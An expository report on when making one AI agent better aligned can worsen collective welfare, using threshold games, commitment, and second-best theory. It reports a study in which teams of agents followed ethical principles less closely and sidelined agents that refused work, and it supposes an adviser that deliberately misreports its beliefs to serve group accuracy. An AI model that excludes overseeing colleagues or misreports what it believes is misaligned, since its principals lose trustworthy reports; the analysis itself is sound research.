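# When making one AI agent better aligned makes the collective outcome worse

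## What the claim says, and three meanings of "better aligned"

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Developers mostly align one system at a time, but the systems then interact with others as they trade, share roads and servers, and bargain for their users. Improving one system can change how the others behave. Under some conditions, this leaves the whole group worse off, even if the improvement only made one member care more about the common good.

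A small game makes the idea concrete. Four agents each hold one unit. Each either keeps it or gives it up, and if at least two give, all four receive 2, whether they gave or not. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use this game, the Collective Risk Dilemma, to test strategies that language models write. In their reading the gifts pay for averting a disaster, which takes a minimum number of contributors. With four players the payoffs are these:

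| Number of givers | Each giver gets | Each keeper gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |

If one agent starts giving its unit while the other three keep theirs, the total drops from 4 to 3, because the unit is lost and produces nothing. If a second agent also gives, the total rises to 10. Each gift after that is wasted and lowers the total by 1.

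### The terms

A payoff is what an agent receives from an outcome. An objective is what the agent tries to maximize, which may or may not be its own payoff. Welfare, or W, is the sum of everyone's payoffs, shown in the last column of the table. W doesn't show how payoffs are distributed. With two givers, for example, each giver gets 2 and each keeper gets 3. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes an alternative that ranks outcomes by how the worst-off member fares. By that standard, the lone gift still makes the outcome worse, because the lowest payoff falls from 1 to 0. The outcomes with two, three and four givers tie, because the lowest payoff in each is 2.

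An agent's best response is the action that serves its objective best, given what the others do. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should keep if nobody else gives, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. It should give if exactly one other agent gives (2 rather than 1), and keep if two or three others give (3 rather than 2).

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each agent's action is a best response to the others. If no agent chooses at random, this game has two kinds of equilibrium. Either everyone keeps, for a total of 4, or exactly two agents give, for a total of 10. The row with one giver is not an equilibrium because the giver would rather keep and each keeper would rather give.

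### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is a case in which making one agent better aligned lowers welfare. Only that agent's objective changes, while every agent's options and information stay the same. The other agents may still behave differently as a result, and the effects of that count towards the outcome.

An alignment weight, θ, gives one way to put a number on the change. Let the agent maximise

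(1 − θ) × its own payoff + θ × W.

At θ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at θ = 1 it cares only about welfare. In these terms, a reversal occurs when W falls as one agent's θ rises.

The drop from 4 to 3 in the table is not yet a reversal by this definition, because it assumes that the other three agents don't respond. Suppose instead that one agent always gives and the others are free to respond. Each of them would then gain by becoming the second giver. Once one of them does, the remaining two prefer to keep. The total settles at 10, so the first agent's gift, which looked wasteful on its own, has moved the group out of its bad equilibrium.

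The outcome also depends on whether the other agents adjust one at a time or all at once. In a constructed variant, the group starts at the good equilibrium, where Ann and Bob give, Carol and Dan keep, and the total is 10. Carol then becomes an unconditional giver. If Ann and Bob reconsider one after the other, one of them stops giving and the total returns to 10. If everyone reconsiders at once, Ann and Bob both stop, Carol is the only giver, and the total is 3. Ann, Bob and Dan then each see a single giver, so all three give and the total rises to 8. Next, all three stop. The total swings between 3 and 8 for as long as the agents keep revising at the same time, and it averages 5.5, down from 10.

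In a game with several equilibria, a group's outcome can also fall from 10 to 4 because its members lose confidence in one another, even though no one's objective has changed. Alignment doesn't cause that drop. A fair test therefore compares the worst equilibrium before an agent's objective changes with the worst one after, or the best with the best, or follows the agents from a stated starting point.

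### Three meanings of "better aligned"

In one sense, Carol is better aligned because she behaves as a good agent would in an ideal world where everyone contributes. Rules such as "always contribute" or "never deceive" apply regardless of what others do, but they suit a world in which others follow them too. Four unconditional givers produce 8, which is twice what four keepers produce but less than the 10 that two givers would reach. Economists and philosophers have long distrusted this way of approaching an ideal. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, gives the general objection that the best of the options that fall short of an ideal may look quite unlike it.

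An agent can also be better aligned in having welfare as its objective, the case of θ = 1. Such an agent chooses whatever is best for the group given the others' actions:

| Other agents who give | W if it keeps | W if it gives | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | keep |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | give |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | keep |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | keep |

The lone giver meets the ideal-world standard but fails this one. An agent that wanted the highest total and saw nobody else giving would keep its unit. It would give the unit if it could fix its choice before the others chose, because its gift would then lead a second agent to give. Game theorists call that ability commitment, and the ordinary definition of a best response does not include it.

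Korinek and Balwit help explain why the two standards differ. They point out that an agent's actions follow once its goals and environment are fully specified, so one can translate goals into actions and back. In a game, the environment includes the other agents. The same goal can therefore lead an agent to give in one group and keep in another, and a fixed rule of conduct can stop expressing that goal when the group changes.

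The selfish agent also makes exactly the choices in the last column. Raising one agent's θ from 0 to 1 therefore leaves the equilibria of this game unchanged, so it can't cause a reversal of this kind, and it doesn't provide a cure either. Korinek and Balwit write that if the people who set AI systems' goals were perfectly altruistic, the problem of aligning those systems with society would be solved. They are right about goals, but altruistic goals don't guarantee the best outcome. Four perfect altruists can stay at a total of 4 when 10 is possible, because each correctly judges that moving alone would do harm.

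Under the third meaning, the one a customer is likely to have in mind, a better aligned agent serves its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) more faithfully. Korinek and Balwit call this direct alignment and contrast it with social alignment, which takes account of everyone the system affects. Their examples of direct alignment without social alignment include a recommendation system that a developer builds to keep users engaged. The system succeeds, political polarisation rises sharply, and the developer leaves it running.

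Which of the three meanings coincide depends on the game. In the threshold game, a welfare objective and faithful service to a selfish principal lead to the same choices, while "always give" leads to different ones. Willis and colleagues also study a public goods game, in which each gift doubles in value and all the players share the result equally. With four players, the giver gives up 1 unit and each player receives half a unit, so a gift adds 1 to the total whatever the others do. Here "always give" and the welfare objective agree, but faithful service to a selfish principal means never giving. Making an agent more faithful to such a principal therefore lowers welfare even if no one else responds. This mechanism is much simpler than the one at work when Carol starts giving.

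### Claims that resemble it

People often confuse the claim about reversals with the observation that well-aligned agents can form a badly behaved group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model twelve business tasks, once as a single agent and once as a team with divided roles. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on business goals than the single agent but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. On consultancy proposals, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers excluded cases where an agent refused the job. They conclude that "alignment does not compose by default".

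The experiment compares different organisations built from the same model, so it doesn't test for reversals, which would require improving one member of a fixed organisation. One observation from the transcripts comes closer to such a test. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped writing to them and finished the proposal among themselves. The others were responding to aligned agents, but their response appears only to have cancelled those agents' influence. For a reversal, the finished proposal would have to be worse than if nobody had refused.

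Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that conformity, or deference to a dominant agent, can lead a group to irrational or unjust results. Großmann (2026) reviews several recent experiments of this sort in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* and concedes that they use different notions of alignment, and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. Even if one did, it would show only that aligned agents do not guarantee a good collective outcome. It could still be true that making any one agent better aligned always improves that outcome.

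Two related papers concern agents' ability, and neither makes any agent care more about the group. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models decide, round after round, whether to draw on a shared resource with room for only some of them. When there was room for fewer than about half, populations of diverse models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population did, but when there was ample room they hardly overloaded it at all. The simplest population had some help, because its agents flipped coins whose odds Johnson had set to match the capacity, which the learning agents never saw. The experiment varies how the agents predict, learn and group together, but not the rule that rewards them. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) also starts from the point that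 more capable agents need not form a more capable collective, and looks for the cause in how private observations become shared grounds for action.

Finally, a large literature deals with a single powerful agent whose objective is nearly right. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward covers only some of them, and derives the conditions under which endlessly optimising that reward drives the principal's utility arbitrarily low. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result in which random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. In these models, the harm starts from an error in the agent's objective and no other agent needs to react, whereas a reversal can happen even when the improved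 agent's objective contains no error.

Counting how often an agent agrees with people is a poor measure of how close its values are to theirs, even when the agent acts alone. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. An agent that agrees with them on the first three settings but rates the crash at 1 will choose the crash. For comparison, this report adds a second agent that is wrong about two settings and gives its top rating to the one worth 0.7. The second agent agrees with people less often but does far less damage. The weight θ avoids this problem because it is placed on welfare itself, not on an imperfect copy of it.

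### The theory that bears on the question

Three bodies of theory help determine when reversals occur. Welfare economics contributes the general theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. In Wiens's summary, if one sector of an economy fails to meet the conditions for efficiency, reaching the highest attainable welfare will typically require all the other sectors to depart from those conditions too. Lipsey (2012) draws the practical conclusion in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its context. The theory applies most directly to agents that behave as they would in an ideal world. It removes the presumption that a step towards the ideal is a gain, but it is little help in predicting how self-interested agents would respond to that step. Game theory can be used to calculate how the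 other agents' best responses change when one agent's objective changes, and so whether welfare rises or falls. The relevant work covers traffic (including Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver), markets with few sellers, and repeated dealings. The theory of learning models how agents adapt to one another, without assuming that they have already reached an equilibrium. In Johnson's calculations, identical models that adapt by trial and error can herd together, and they overload a scarce resource more than any other population he studied.

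## When aligning one agent cannot make things worse

Suppose agent 1's objective is (1 − θ)u₁ + θW, where u₁ is its own payoff, W is welfare, and θ is its alignment weight. In three situations, raising θ while changing nothing else cannot lower welfare, though each guarantee has conditions.

### The direct effect and the response effect

Let every action be a quantity that an agent can vary smoothly, such as effort. Write a₁ for agent 1's action and aⱼ for the action of any other agent j. When θ rises slightly, agent 1 moves, the others adjust, and welfare changes at the rate

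dW/dθ = [∂W/∂a₁ + Σⱼ (∂W/∂aⱼ)(daⱼ/da₁)] × (da₁/dθ).

The factor outside the brackets is how far agent 1 moves. The first term inside is how much each unit of that movement changes welfare if no other agent moves. Their product is the direct effect. In the sum, daⱼ/da₁ is how far agent j shifts per unit of agent 1's movement once all the others have finished adjusting, and ∂W/∂aⱼ is how much each unit of that shift changes welfare. The sum multiplied by agent 1's movement is the response effect. In a constructed example, agent 1 raises its action by one unit, which alone would add 3 to welfare. A second agent responds by cutting its action by two units, each worth 2, so welfare changes by 3 − 4 = −1.

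The direct effect is never negative when actions are smooth and the equilibrium is stable, meaning that the agents return to it after a small disturbance. Only the response effect can then produce a reversal. An agent with θ between 0 and 1 settles where (1 − θ)∂u₁/∂a₁ + θ∂W/∂a₁ = 0. If increasing a₁ slightly from that point would help the group, it must hurt agent 1. Putting more weight on welfare therefore moves agent 1 in the direction that helps the group. The other agents' reactions can make that move larger or smaller, but they can't reverse its direction if the equilibrium is stable.

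At θ = 1, agent 1 chooses the a₁ that is best for welfare given what the others do, so ∂W/∂a₁ = 0. The direct effect is therefore zero, and only the response effect remains. If the response effect is negative, welfare would be higher with θ slightly below 1, and if it is positive, welfare would be higher with θ slightly above 1, where agent 1 gives others' payoffs more weight than its own. Full alignment is therefore optimal only if the response effect is also zero.

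Economists have applied the same reasoning to players who are almost entirely self-interested. Heifetz and colleagues (2007) study players whose objectives depart slightly from their own payoffs. A small departure has almost no direct effect on a player's payoff, because the player was already maximising it, but the resulting change in other players' actions can affect that payoff substantially. They find that evolution generically favours some departure. Near full alignment, the same reasoning applies to welfare instead of the player's own payoff. A small change in the player's objective has almost no direct effect on welfare, so other players' reactions determine whether welfare rises or falls.

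### If nobody responds

When the other agents keep their actions fixed, a rise in θ cannot lower welfare. Suppose agent 1 chooses one action at weight θ and switches to another at a higher weight θ′. Let Δu be the resulting change in its own payoff and ΔW the change in welfare. Agent 1 preferred the old action at θ, so (1 − θ)Δu + θΔW ≤ 0. It prefers the new one at θ′, so (1 − θ′)Δu + θ′ΔW ≥ 0. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives ΔW ≥ Δu, because θ′ > θ. If welfare had fallen, agent 1's own payoff would therefore have fallen at least as much, and the left side of the second inequality would be negative, which is a contradiction.

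The public goods game that Willis and colleagues study fits this case, because one player's contribution doesn't change what selfish players do, but the threshold game does not. The guarantee no longer holds if even one other agent responds to the change, even if that agent ignores it this week and adapts next month.

### If the agent can commit

The other agents can now respond, but agent 1 fixes its action first. Economists call this Stackelberg leadership, with agent 1 as the leader and the others as followers. According to *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), the leader must be unable to go back on its choice, and the follower must see that choice before moving.

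His example has two players. Player 1 earns 1 more from going up than from going down, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore expects "up" and replies "left", and each gets 1. If player 1 can commit to "down" in advance, player 2 does better by replying "right", so player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. Announcing "down" without being bound to it doesn't work, because player 2 knows that a selfish player 1 would switch back to "up" to earn the extra 1.

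A fully aligned leader can always repeat its old action. If the others have only one response to each action, they will then respond as before, and welfare will be unchanged. The leader will choose a different action only if welfare ends up at least as high, so welfare cannot fall. In the formula, a committed agent with θ = 1 sets the whole bracket to zero, not just its first term. Welfare also cannot fall after a smaller increase in θ if the agent could commit both before and after the change. The proof for fixed actions then applies, with the others' responses included in Δu and ΔW.

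That last condition matters because a leader uses commitment to pursue whatever objective it has. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, identify two-player games in which the follower does worse when the other player leads than in any equilibrium of simultaneous play. A mostly selfish agent that gains the power to commit could lower welfare, but its options would have changed as well as its objective. Conitzer mentions research on a more benign arrangement, in which one party controls part of a system and acts for the good of the whole system while many selfish users respond.

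Leonardos and Melolidakis also work through the Traveler's Dilemma, where commitment is worth a great deal. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each wants to undercut the other by 1, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, for a total of 4. A selfish leader does best by committing to pick 100, 99 or 97 at random with equal probability. The follower replies with 99, and each receives 98⅓ on average.

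In a constructed extension, player 1 is fully aligned and player 2 stays selfish. The total is always twice the lower number. If player 1 commits first, it names 100, player 2 names 99, and the total is 198. Without commitment, 100 and 99 is still an equilibrium, but so is the pair of 2s, because player 1 can't raise the total once player 2 has named 2. At a weight of θ = 0.99 and without commitment, the pair of 2s is the only pure-strategy equilibrium, because player 1 would rather match player 2's number than take the penalty, while player 2 would rather undercut. With commitment, the total at that weight is still 198.

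The guarantee is weaker when a follower has several equally good responses. In a two-player game, the leader can usually break the tie by changing the probabilities of its actions. In Conitzer's example, the follower is indifferent when the leader plays down exactly half the time, but not when it plays down 51% of the time. This method fails in a game given by Leonardos and Melolidakis, where the follower receives 1 whatever happens and the leader can guarantee itself only −1, although 2 is possible. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) defines a common solution concept, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in a way that avoids the problem by assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

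With more than one follower, the problem is harder to avoid. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that a leader facing one follower does at least as well as in simultaneous play, when the two sets of equilibrium payoffs are compared as wholes. They report that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. One reason is that the followers still play a game among themselves after the leader moves. If the leader repeats its action from simultaneous play, the followers' old responses remain an equilibrium of that game, but the followers may settle on another.

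Followers may also see the leader's choice imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage. If the follower is certain what the leader will do, it attributes any surprising observation to noise and doesn't react, so the leader might as well choose as if both were moving at once. But *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, varied the quality of the signal and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. Bagwell's result is a warning about relying on commitment that others can barely observe, but the experiment gives little reason to think that every small error in observation destroys its value.

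Partial commitment can be worse for a leader than none. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) considers a leader that can only narrow its options and must choose among the remaining ones later. In one example, two firms would each produce 5/11 of a unit if they moved simultaneously. Instead, the leader must first commit either to outputs above 1/8 and up to 1/3, or to all other outputs. If it picks the second set, the follower may expect it to produce only 1/8, and would then produce so much that 1/8 would be the leader's best choice. To avoid this, the leader picks the first set, produces 1/3, and earns about a third less than it would if the firms moved simultaneously.

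Bizzotto and colleagues show that a leader with the option not to commit never gets less than its lowest simultaneous-move payoff. This guarantee is of limited use to an aligned agent, because better alignment can make the collective outcome worse in simultaneous play. To rule this out, the agent must be able to commit to any action it chooses.

Many simple games have a good equilibrium for an aligned agent even without commitment. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that if a leader's best commitment is a single action rather than a lottery, that action and the follower's reply are also an equilibrium of simultaneous play. When the leader is fully aligned, this equilibrium is at least as good for welfare as any equilibrium the pair could have reached when agent 1 was selfish. A reversal in such a game can therefore happen only if the agents reach a worse equilibrium. The result covers two-player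 games with finitely many actions and without certain payoff ties, so it excludes games with a continuous range of actions, such as most models of markets.

### If everyone else is already aligned

Aligning the last agent in an otherwise aligned group makes the best possible outcome an equilibrium. If every agent maximises W and the group is already at the highest W available, no agent can raise W by changing only its own behaviour. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) traces this observation to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on the economic theory of teams.

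The formula shows that alignment among the other agents is a second form of protection. An aligned agent j has already chosen the aⱼ that is best for welfare, so ∂W/∂aⱼ = 0 and its response has no first-order effect on W. If every other agent is aligned, the response effect is zero and only the direct effect remains. Something similar holds for larger changes if all the agents are fully aligned and revise their actions one at a time, because each revision either raises W or leaves it unchanged.

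Neither argument rules out other, worse equilibria. In a constructed example, two agents each choose A or B, and welfare is as follows:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 5 |

Agent 2 is fully aligned. Agent 1 is selfish and earns 1 from A and nothing from B, whatever agent 2 does, so it always plays A. Agent 2 can predict this and plays A too, so the only equilibrium has a welfare of 10.

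Once agent 1 is aligned, both playing B is also an equilibrium, because either agent would reduce the outcome from 5 to 0 by switching alone. This equilibrium exists from θ = 1/6 upwards, because if agent 2 plays B, agent 1 values A at 1 − θ and B at 5θ. If neither agent randomises, the worst equilibrium has dropped from 10 to 5, while the best is still 10. If both agents are fully aligned and may randomise, there is also an equilibrium in which each plays A a third of the time, with an average outcome of 3⅓.

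A pair that starts at 10 has no reason to leave, and agent 2 will stick with A as long as it thinks the chance of agent 1 doing so is above one third. But a loss of confidence could now move the pair, which it could not have done before the change, because agent 1's selfishness made it predictable. Theory alone can't rule out the bad outcome. *Learning coordination through new actions* (2023) quotes the economist Simon Weidenholzer's remark that no refinement of the equilibrium concept can discard a strict equilibrium, in which each agent would strictly lose by switching. The paper's remedy is to give one player an additional action, which lets that player force coordination on the equilibrium it prefers.

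A selfish agent can also be useful because it is willing to move first. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) uses the weight θ in games where agents choose facilities and the users of each facility split its cost. In a constructed example, four agents share an old facility that costs 8, while a new one would cost 1. A selfish agent pays 2 and would pay only 1 at the new facility, so it moves. With θ = 0.6, the agent also considers that opening a second facility raises the group's total cost by 1. It gives its own saving of 1 a weight of 0.4 and the group's extra cost a weight of 0.6, so it stays.

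If three agents have θ = 0.6 and the fourth is selfish, the fourth opens the new facility, the others follow, and the bill falls to 1. If the fourth agent also has θ = 0.6, all four can stay put, leaving the bill at 8. Chen and colleagues show that, in cost-sharing games generally, the worst equilibrium can become arbitrarily expensive relative to the cheapest arrangement as altruism rises. Meanwhile, their upper bound on the cost of the best equilibrium falls towards the cost of the cheapest arrangement. Their results compare whole groups with different levels of altruism, so the evidence that aligning a single agent can make the outcome worse comes from the constructed example.

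Identical agents can also have trouble dividing work between them. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. Serving both groups is worth 2 and serving one is worth 1. If each taxi has a permit for a different destination, they serve both. If the taxis are interchangeable and must follow the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, for an average of 1.5. Neither can improve on this alone, because the other's coin toss makes both destinations equally good. Replacing a taxi that always prefers the work trip with an aligned copy of its partner could therefore lower the group's average from 2 to 1.5. Part of the loss would come from the copying, which removes a difference the taxis had used to divide the work.

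All of this assumes that the others are fully aligned. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) constructs a family of two-agent games in which each agent serves its principal perfectly and there is only one equilibrium. As the games grow, the agents' preferences come arbitrarily close to agreement, yet the equilibrium loses nearly all the available welfare. A high average level of agreement evidently doesn't protect a group the way full agreement does. However, these games were specially built. In the paper's randomly generated small games, with its other measures held at 0.9, average welfare was higher when the agents agreed more.

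### What a reversal needs

Putting more weight on welfare can therefore do harm only if at least one guarantee fails. A reversal needs at least one of the following:

- Other agents respond in ways that the aligned agent does not anticipate or cannot commit against. Markets with few sellers provide a standard example, in which the harm disappears once the aligned firm can fix its output first.
- The agent is "better aligned" in a different sense. It follows a rule suited to an ideal world, or serves its own principal more faithfully, and so may knowingly choose an action that lowers welfare.
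- The group reaches a different equilibrium, as when the two agents in the A/B game move from 10 to 5.
- The agents keep adjusting to one another and never settle, so that the average outcome can be worse than any equilibrium they might have reached.

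## The theory of the second best

An agent that follows a rule designed for an ideal world can lower welfare even if nobody reacts to it. Economists met this problem in trade and tax policy, where governments could correct some faults in a market economy but not all of them. In *The General Theory of Second Best*, Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) proved that correcting one fault while others remain is not necessarily a gain, though many people had assumed it was.

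### The theorem

Suppose someone chooses quantities x₁, …, xₙ to make F(x) as large as possible, subject to a limit Φ(x) = 0. In an economy, the quantities are amounts of goods, F is social welfare, and Φ describes what producers can make. Write Fᵢ and Φᵢ for the rates at which F and Φ change as xᵢ rises. The Lagrangian method, a standard way of maximising under a limit, combines the two into F − λΦ, where λ measures how much the limit costs. At the best point a small change in any xᵢ leaves this expression unchanged, so Fᵢ = λΦᵢ for every good. Dividing by the same condition for good n removes λ:

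Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ.

The left side is the rate at which people are willing to exchange good i for good n. The right side is the rate at which producers can switch from making one to the other. If the two rates differed, some reallocation would make people better off. In an ideal competitive market, every price equals marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), and the condition holds for all goods at once.

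Now add a fault that nobody can remove. The producer of good 1 always charges k times its marginal cost, so that

F₁/Fₙ = kΦ₁/Φₙ, with k ≠ 1.

The expression to maximise becomes F − βΦ − μ(F₁/Fₙ − kΦ₁/Φₙ), where β and μ measure the cost of the two constraints. Let Hᵢ be the rate at which the part in brackets changes as xᵢ rises. Then Fᵢ = βΦᵢ + μHᵢ, and dividing as before gives

Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βΦᵢ + μHᵢ)/(βΦₙ + μHₙ).

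This agrees with the ideal condition only if μ = 0, meaning the fault does no harm, or if Hᵢ/Hₙ happens to equal Φᵢ/Φₙ. In every other case, the best attainable outcome violates the ideal condition for good i, even though the planner could have met it. Wiens, who reconstructs the proof, stresses that nothing in it is specific to economics.

The direction of the departure depends on Hᵢ, which captures how good i affects the relative value and relative cost of goods 1 and n. Lipsey and Lancaster give the example of a tax on one good, with the revenue returned to buyers. If that tax has to stay, the best policy may tax some other goods more heavily than the first, tax others more lightly and subsidise the rest.

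Not every obstacle has this effect, as Wiens also notes. Suppose the obstacle fixes x₁ itself at a bad value c. The added term is then μ(x₁ − c), which doesn't vary with any other quantity, so the ideal conditions still hold for every pair of goods that excludes good 1. The theorem's problem arises when a producer keeps applying a faulty rule and therefore changes its output when others change theirs. The same distinction applies to agents. If one agent is stuck at a bad action, the others should still act so that ∂W/∂a = 0, although this may require a different action than it would in an ideal world. If the faulty agent reacts to them, even that condition fails because of the response effect.

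Lipsey's 2012 critique of Ng contains a numerical case. People consume three goods, X, Y and Z, which cost the same to produce and which they value equally. X carries no tax, and the tax on Y has to stay. Ideally Z would carry no tax either, but the tax on Y already pushes people towards X and Z. A moderate tax on Z pushes some of them back to Y:

| Tax on Y | Best tax on Z | Removing a tax on Z lowers welfare if the tax is below |
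|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 26.1% | 61% |

In this model, the best tax on Z is the average of the taxes on the other two goods, weighted by how much people buy of each. When Y has a 100% tax, people buy about a third as much Y as X, so the best tax on Z is 26%.

Lipsey concludes that applying the ideal rule in such a case can be "seriously harmful", but his model gives only weak support for that. With an exponent of one third in the utility function, which reproduces his figures, abolishing the 26% tax on Z does as much harm as losing just under 1% of the country's resources. With a 10% tax on Y, abolishing the best tax on Z does as much harm as losing a few hundredths of a percent.

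### What the theorem leaves open

Lipsey and Lancaster concluded that removing one of several faults may raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. They did not claim that partial reform usually does harm. A situation that meets more of the ideal conditions is not necessarily better than one that meets fewer, or even likely to be. Making a fault uniform does not necessarily help either, so an economy in which every industry is equally monopolised may be no better than one in which the degree of monopoly varies.

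In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey (2017) calls the theorem a purely negative result. He reads it as a reason not to use ideal rules as guides to piecemeal policy, but not as a guide to what to do instead. He rejects some critics' view that it means governments should do nothing until they have solved for the best policy across the whole economy. He adds that he would never have given policy advice to anyone if he had believed that.

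One of the cases that Lipsey and Lancaster collected resembles the alignment of a single agent. The economist S. A. Ozga considered a world of three countries that all impose tariffs. Consumer goods are strict complements, so their output rises or falls together. If one country adopts free trade and the others keep their tariffs, world output of every consumer good can fall. Free trade would be the right policy for that country if all three adopted it.

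### A monopolist that pollutes

The economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that taxing a polluting monopolist can lower welfare. In a constructed version, buyers take q units at a price of p = 1 − q, production costs nothing, and each unit does 0.5 of damage to bystanders. The buyers' total benefit is q − q²/2 and the damage is q/2, so

W = q/2 − q²/2.

Welfare peaks at q = 0.5. A monopolist maximises its revenue, q(1 − q), which also peaks at q = 0.5. It restricts output to keep its price up, and by coincidence the restriction is exactly what the damage calls for. Competition would drive the price down to zero and output up to 1. A regulator can break up the monopoly, charge a tax of 0.5 per unit to cover the damage, or do both:

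| | No tax | Tax of 0.5 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | q = 0.5, W = 0.125 | q = 0.25, W = 0.094 |
| Competition | q = 1, W = 0 | q = 0.5, W = 0.125 |

Either reform alone lowers welfare, and breaking up the monopoly without the tax reduces it to zero. Both reforms together return welfare to its original level.

A reversal doesn't depend on this coincidence. If each unit does damage d, competition is worse than monopoly whenever d is above 0.25. A tax equal to the damage lowers welfare under monopoly whenever d is between 0 and 2/3, because the monopolist was already holding output down. According to the section *17.4 Market Structure and Externalities* of a microeconomics textbook, a competitive market always produces too much of a harmful by-product, and a tax equal to the damage corrects this. Other markets may produce too much or too little, and the same tax does not lead to the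 best outcome there.

Whether breaking up the monopoly counts as better alignment depends on what "better aligned" means. Suppose the firm gives weight θ to welfare and 1 − θ to its profit. Welfare and profit both peak at q = 0.5, so its output stays at 0.5 for every θ from 0 to 1, and no reversal occurs. Welfare falls to 0 if the firm instead adopts the ideal-world rule of pricing at marginal cost. A firm that adds its customers' gains to its profit but ignores the bystanders would look better aligned to an observer who talked only to the customers, but it produces 1 unit, and welfare again falls to 0.

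### Two advisers whose errors cancel

The same thing can happen among agents without a market. In a constructed example, two advisers estimate a quantity and the group acts on the average of their estimates. One adviser is always 1 too high and the other always 1 too low, so the group makes no error. If someone corrects the first adviser, the average is 0.5 too low. If someone then corrects the second, the error returns to 0.

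In general, let the two advisers' errors be e₁ and e₂. Correcting the first adviser changes the group's error from (e₁ + e₂)/2 to e₂/2. This makes the group less accurate when the two errors have opposite signs and e₁ is less than twice the size of e₂. Suppose the second adviser is 1 too low. If the first is 3 too high, correcting the first reduces the size of the group's error from 1 to 0.5, but if the first is only 1.5 too high, the same correction increases it from 0.25 to 0.5.

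The second adviser doesn't change its reports in response to the correction, so the reversal comes entirely from how "better aligned" is defined. Here it means that the corrected adviser behaves as a good adviser would in an ideal group, by reporting the truth. If its objective were instead the group's accuracy, and it knew that its colleague was 1 too low, it would keep reporting 1 too high. The guarantee for agents whose colleagues don't respond would then apply, so greater alignment could not lower welfare. However, the adviser would be misreporting what it believes, which many people would not accept from a well-aligned agent.

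The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that getting closer to an ideal can still be a sound aim if we describe outcomes by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always better. It then looks plausible that the best achievable outcome is also the closest to the ideal. In the advisers' case, the group's accuracy matters in itself, and each adviser's accuracy matters only for what it contributes to the group's. A group with one accurate adviser is therefore closer to the ideal in a respect that has no value of its own. Schwarz's condition excludes most measures of how well a single agent behaves, unless people value that behaviour for its own sake, as some people value honesty.

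### Separate sectors

Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued in 1965 that the theorem does not apply where the parts of an economy don't interact. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, accepts the point but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases. Later work, which Wiens summarises, made their argument precise by showing that the ideal conditions still apply if and only if F and Φ meet certain separability conditions. He regards these as very restrictive for an economy with thousands of products.

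Lipsey's three-good model illustrates how restrictive these conditions are. Z is not separate from Y in the model, even though people enjoy each good independently of the others, because all three goods draw on the same resources and a change in the tax on Z changes purchases of Y. With independent enjoyment and constant costs, the formula gives an Hᵢ of zero for every good except 1 and n, the two goods in the broken condition. The remaining goods should then keep their ideal proportions to one another, but not to those two.

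We can rely on separability in a group of agents only if we know that the faulty agent doesn't react to the corrected one and that neither agent's action changes the value of the other's. The two advisers don't meet the second condition because the group averages their estimates. If each advised on a different decision, correcting either one would improve the overall outcome.

In 1971 Arnold Harberger proposed a weaker requirement, under which a policy's side effects matter only in activities that are already distorted and that the policy also changes. He judged that few activities meet both conditions. Lipsey replies that nearly all activities are distorted, and that nobody has shown that a typical policy changes only a few of them. Harberger's approach nevertheless became part of cost–benefit analysis, according to *Second‐Best Theory*, a 2017 survey of what followed the 1956 paper.

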